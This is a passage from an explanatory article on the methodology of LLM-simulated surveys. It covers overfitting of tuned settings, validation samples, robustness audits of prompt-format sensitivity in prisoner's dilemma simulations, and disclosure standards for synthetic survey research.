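If a researcher tries 81 versions of her settings on 200 people and keeps the one with the smallest differences between synthetic and human answers, those differences will tend to be smaller than in the rest of the population, and her standard error will be too small. Survey researchers guard against this by registering their methods before they see the data, as Bafna and colleagues did in Baltimore. A researcher can also choose the settings on old questions and test them on new ones. The validation sample should not include the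 people whose answers she used to choose the settings.

### Robustness audits and disclosure

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argue that researchers should deliberately vary their simulation settings and report which conclusions still hold. They studied models that interact with each other or with fixed strategies, not models that answer questionnaires. In one experiment, models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They presented the same persona to the models as a paragraph, a list or a table. Changing only this format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but another model's by 1 point.

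Each move in a game affects the next, so a small change can grow. Effects this large may therefore be less likely when every persona answers separately. But the two models differed, so an audit of one model cannot establish that another is reliable. Ye and colleagues also argue that stronger claims need stronger audits. A researcher looking for ideas might check a few prompts and models, but one advising a government should test many more of her choices. Like ρ, an audit cannot detect errors that every version shares, so it cannot replace a validation sample.

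Readers can judge these remedies only if researchers publish what they did. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has long expected pollsters to disclose their sponsor, question wording, sampling method, dates and weighting. In 2026 it issued a report on responsible AI integration, a year after Esomar published its guidance for buyers of synthetic data. Hou and Wang list what researchers should keep for a synthetic survey: the questionnaire version, the exact model, the date, the prompt, the settings that control the model's output, the rule for turning output into answers, and the analysis rules. They also want a record of refusals and failed answers, because dropping these can change the result. Readers of a poll usually look first for the number of interviews, and the closest equivalent in a corrected synthetic survey is the number of people in the validation sample,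 not the number of personas.
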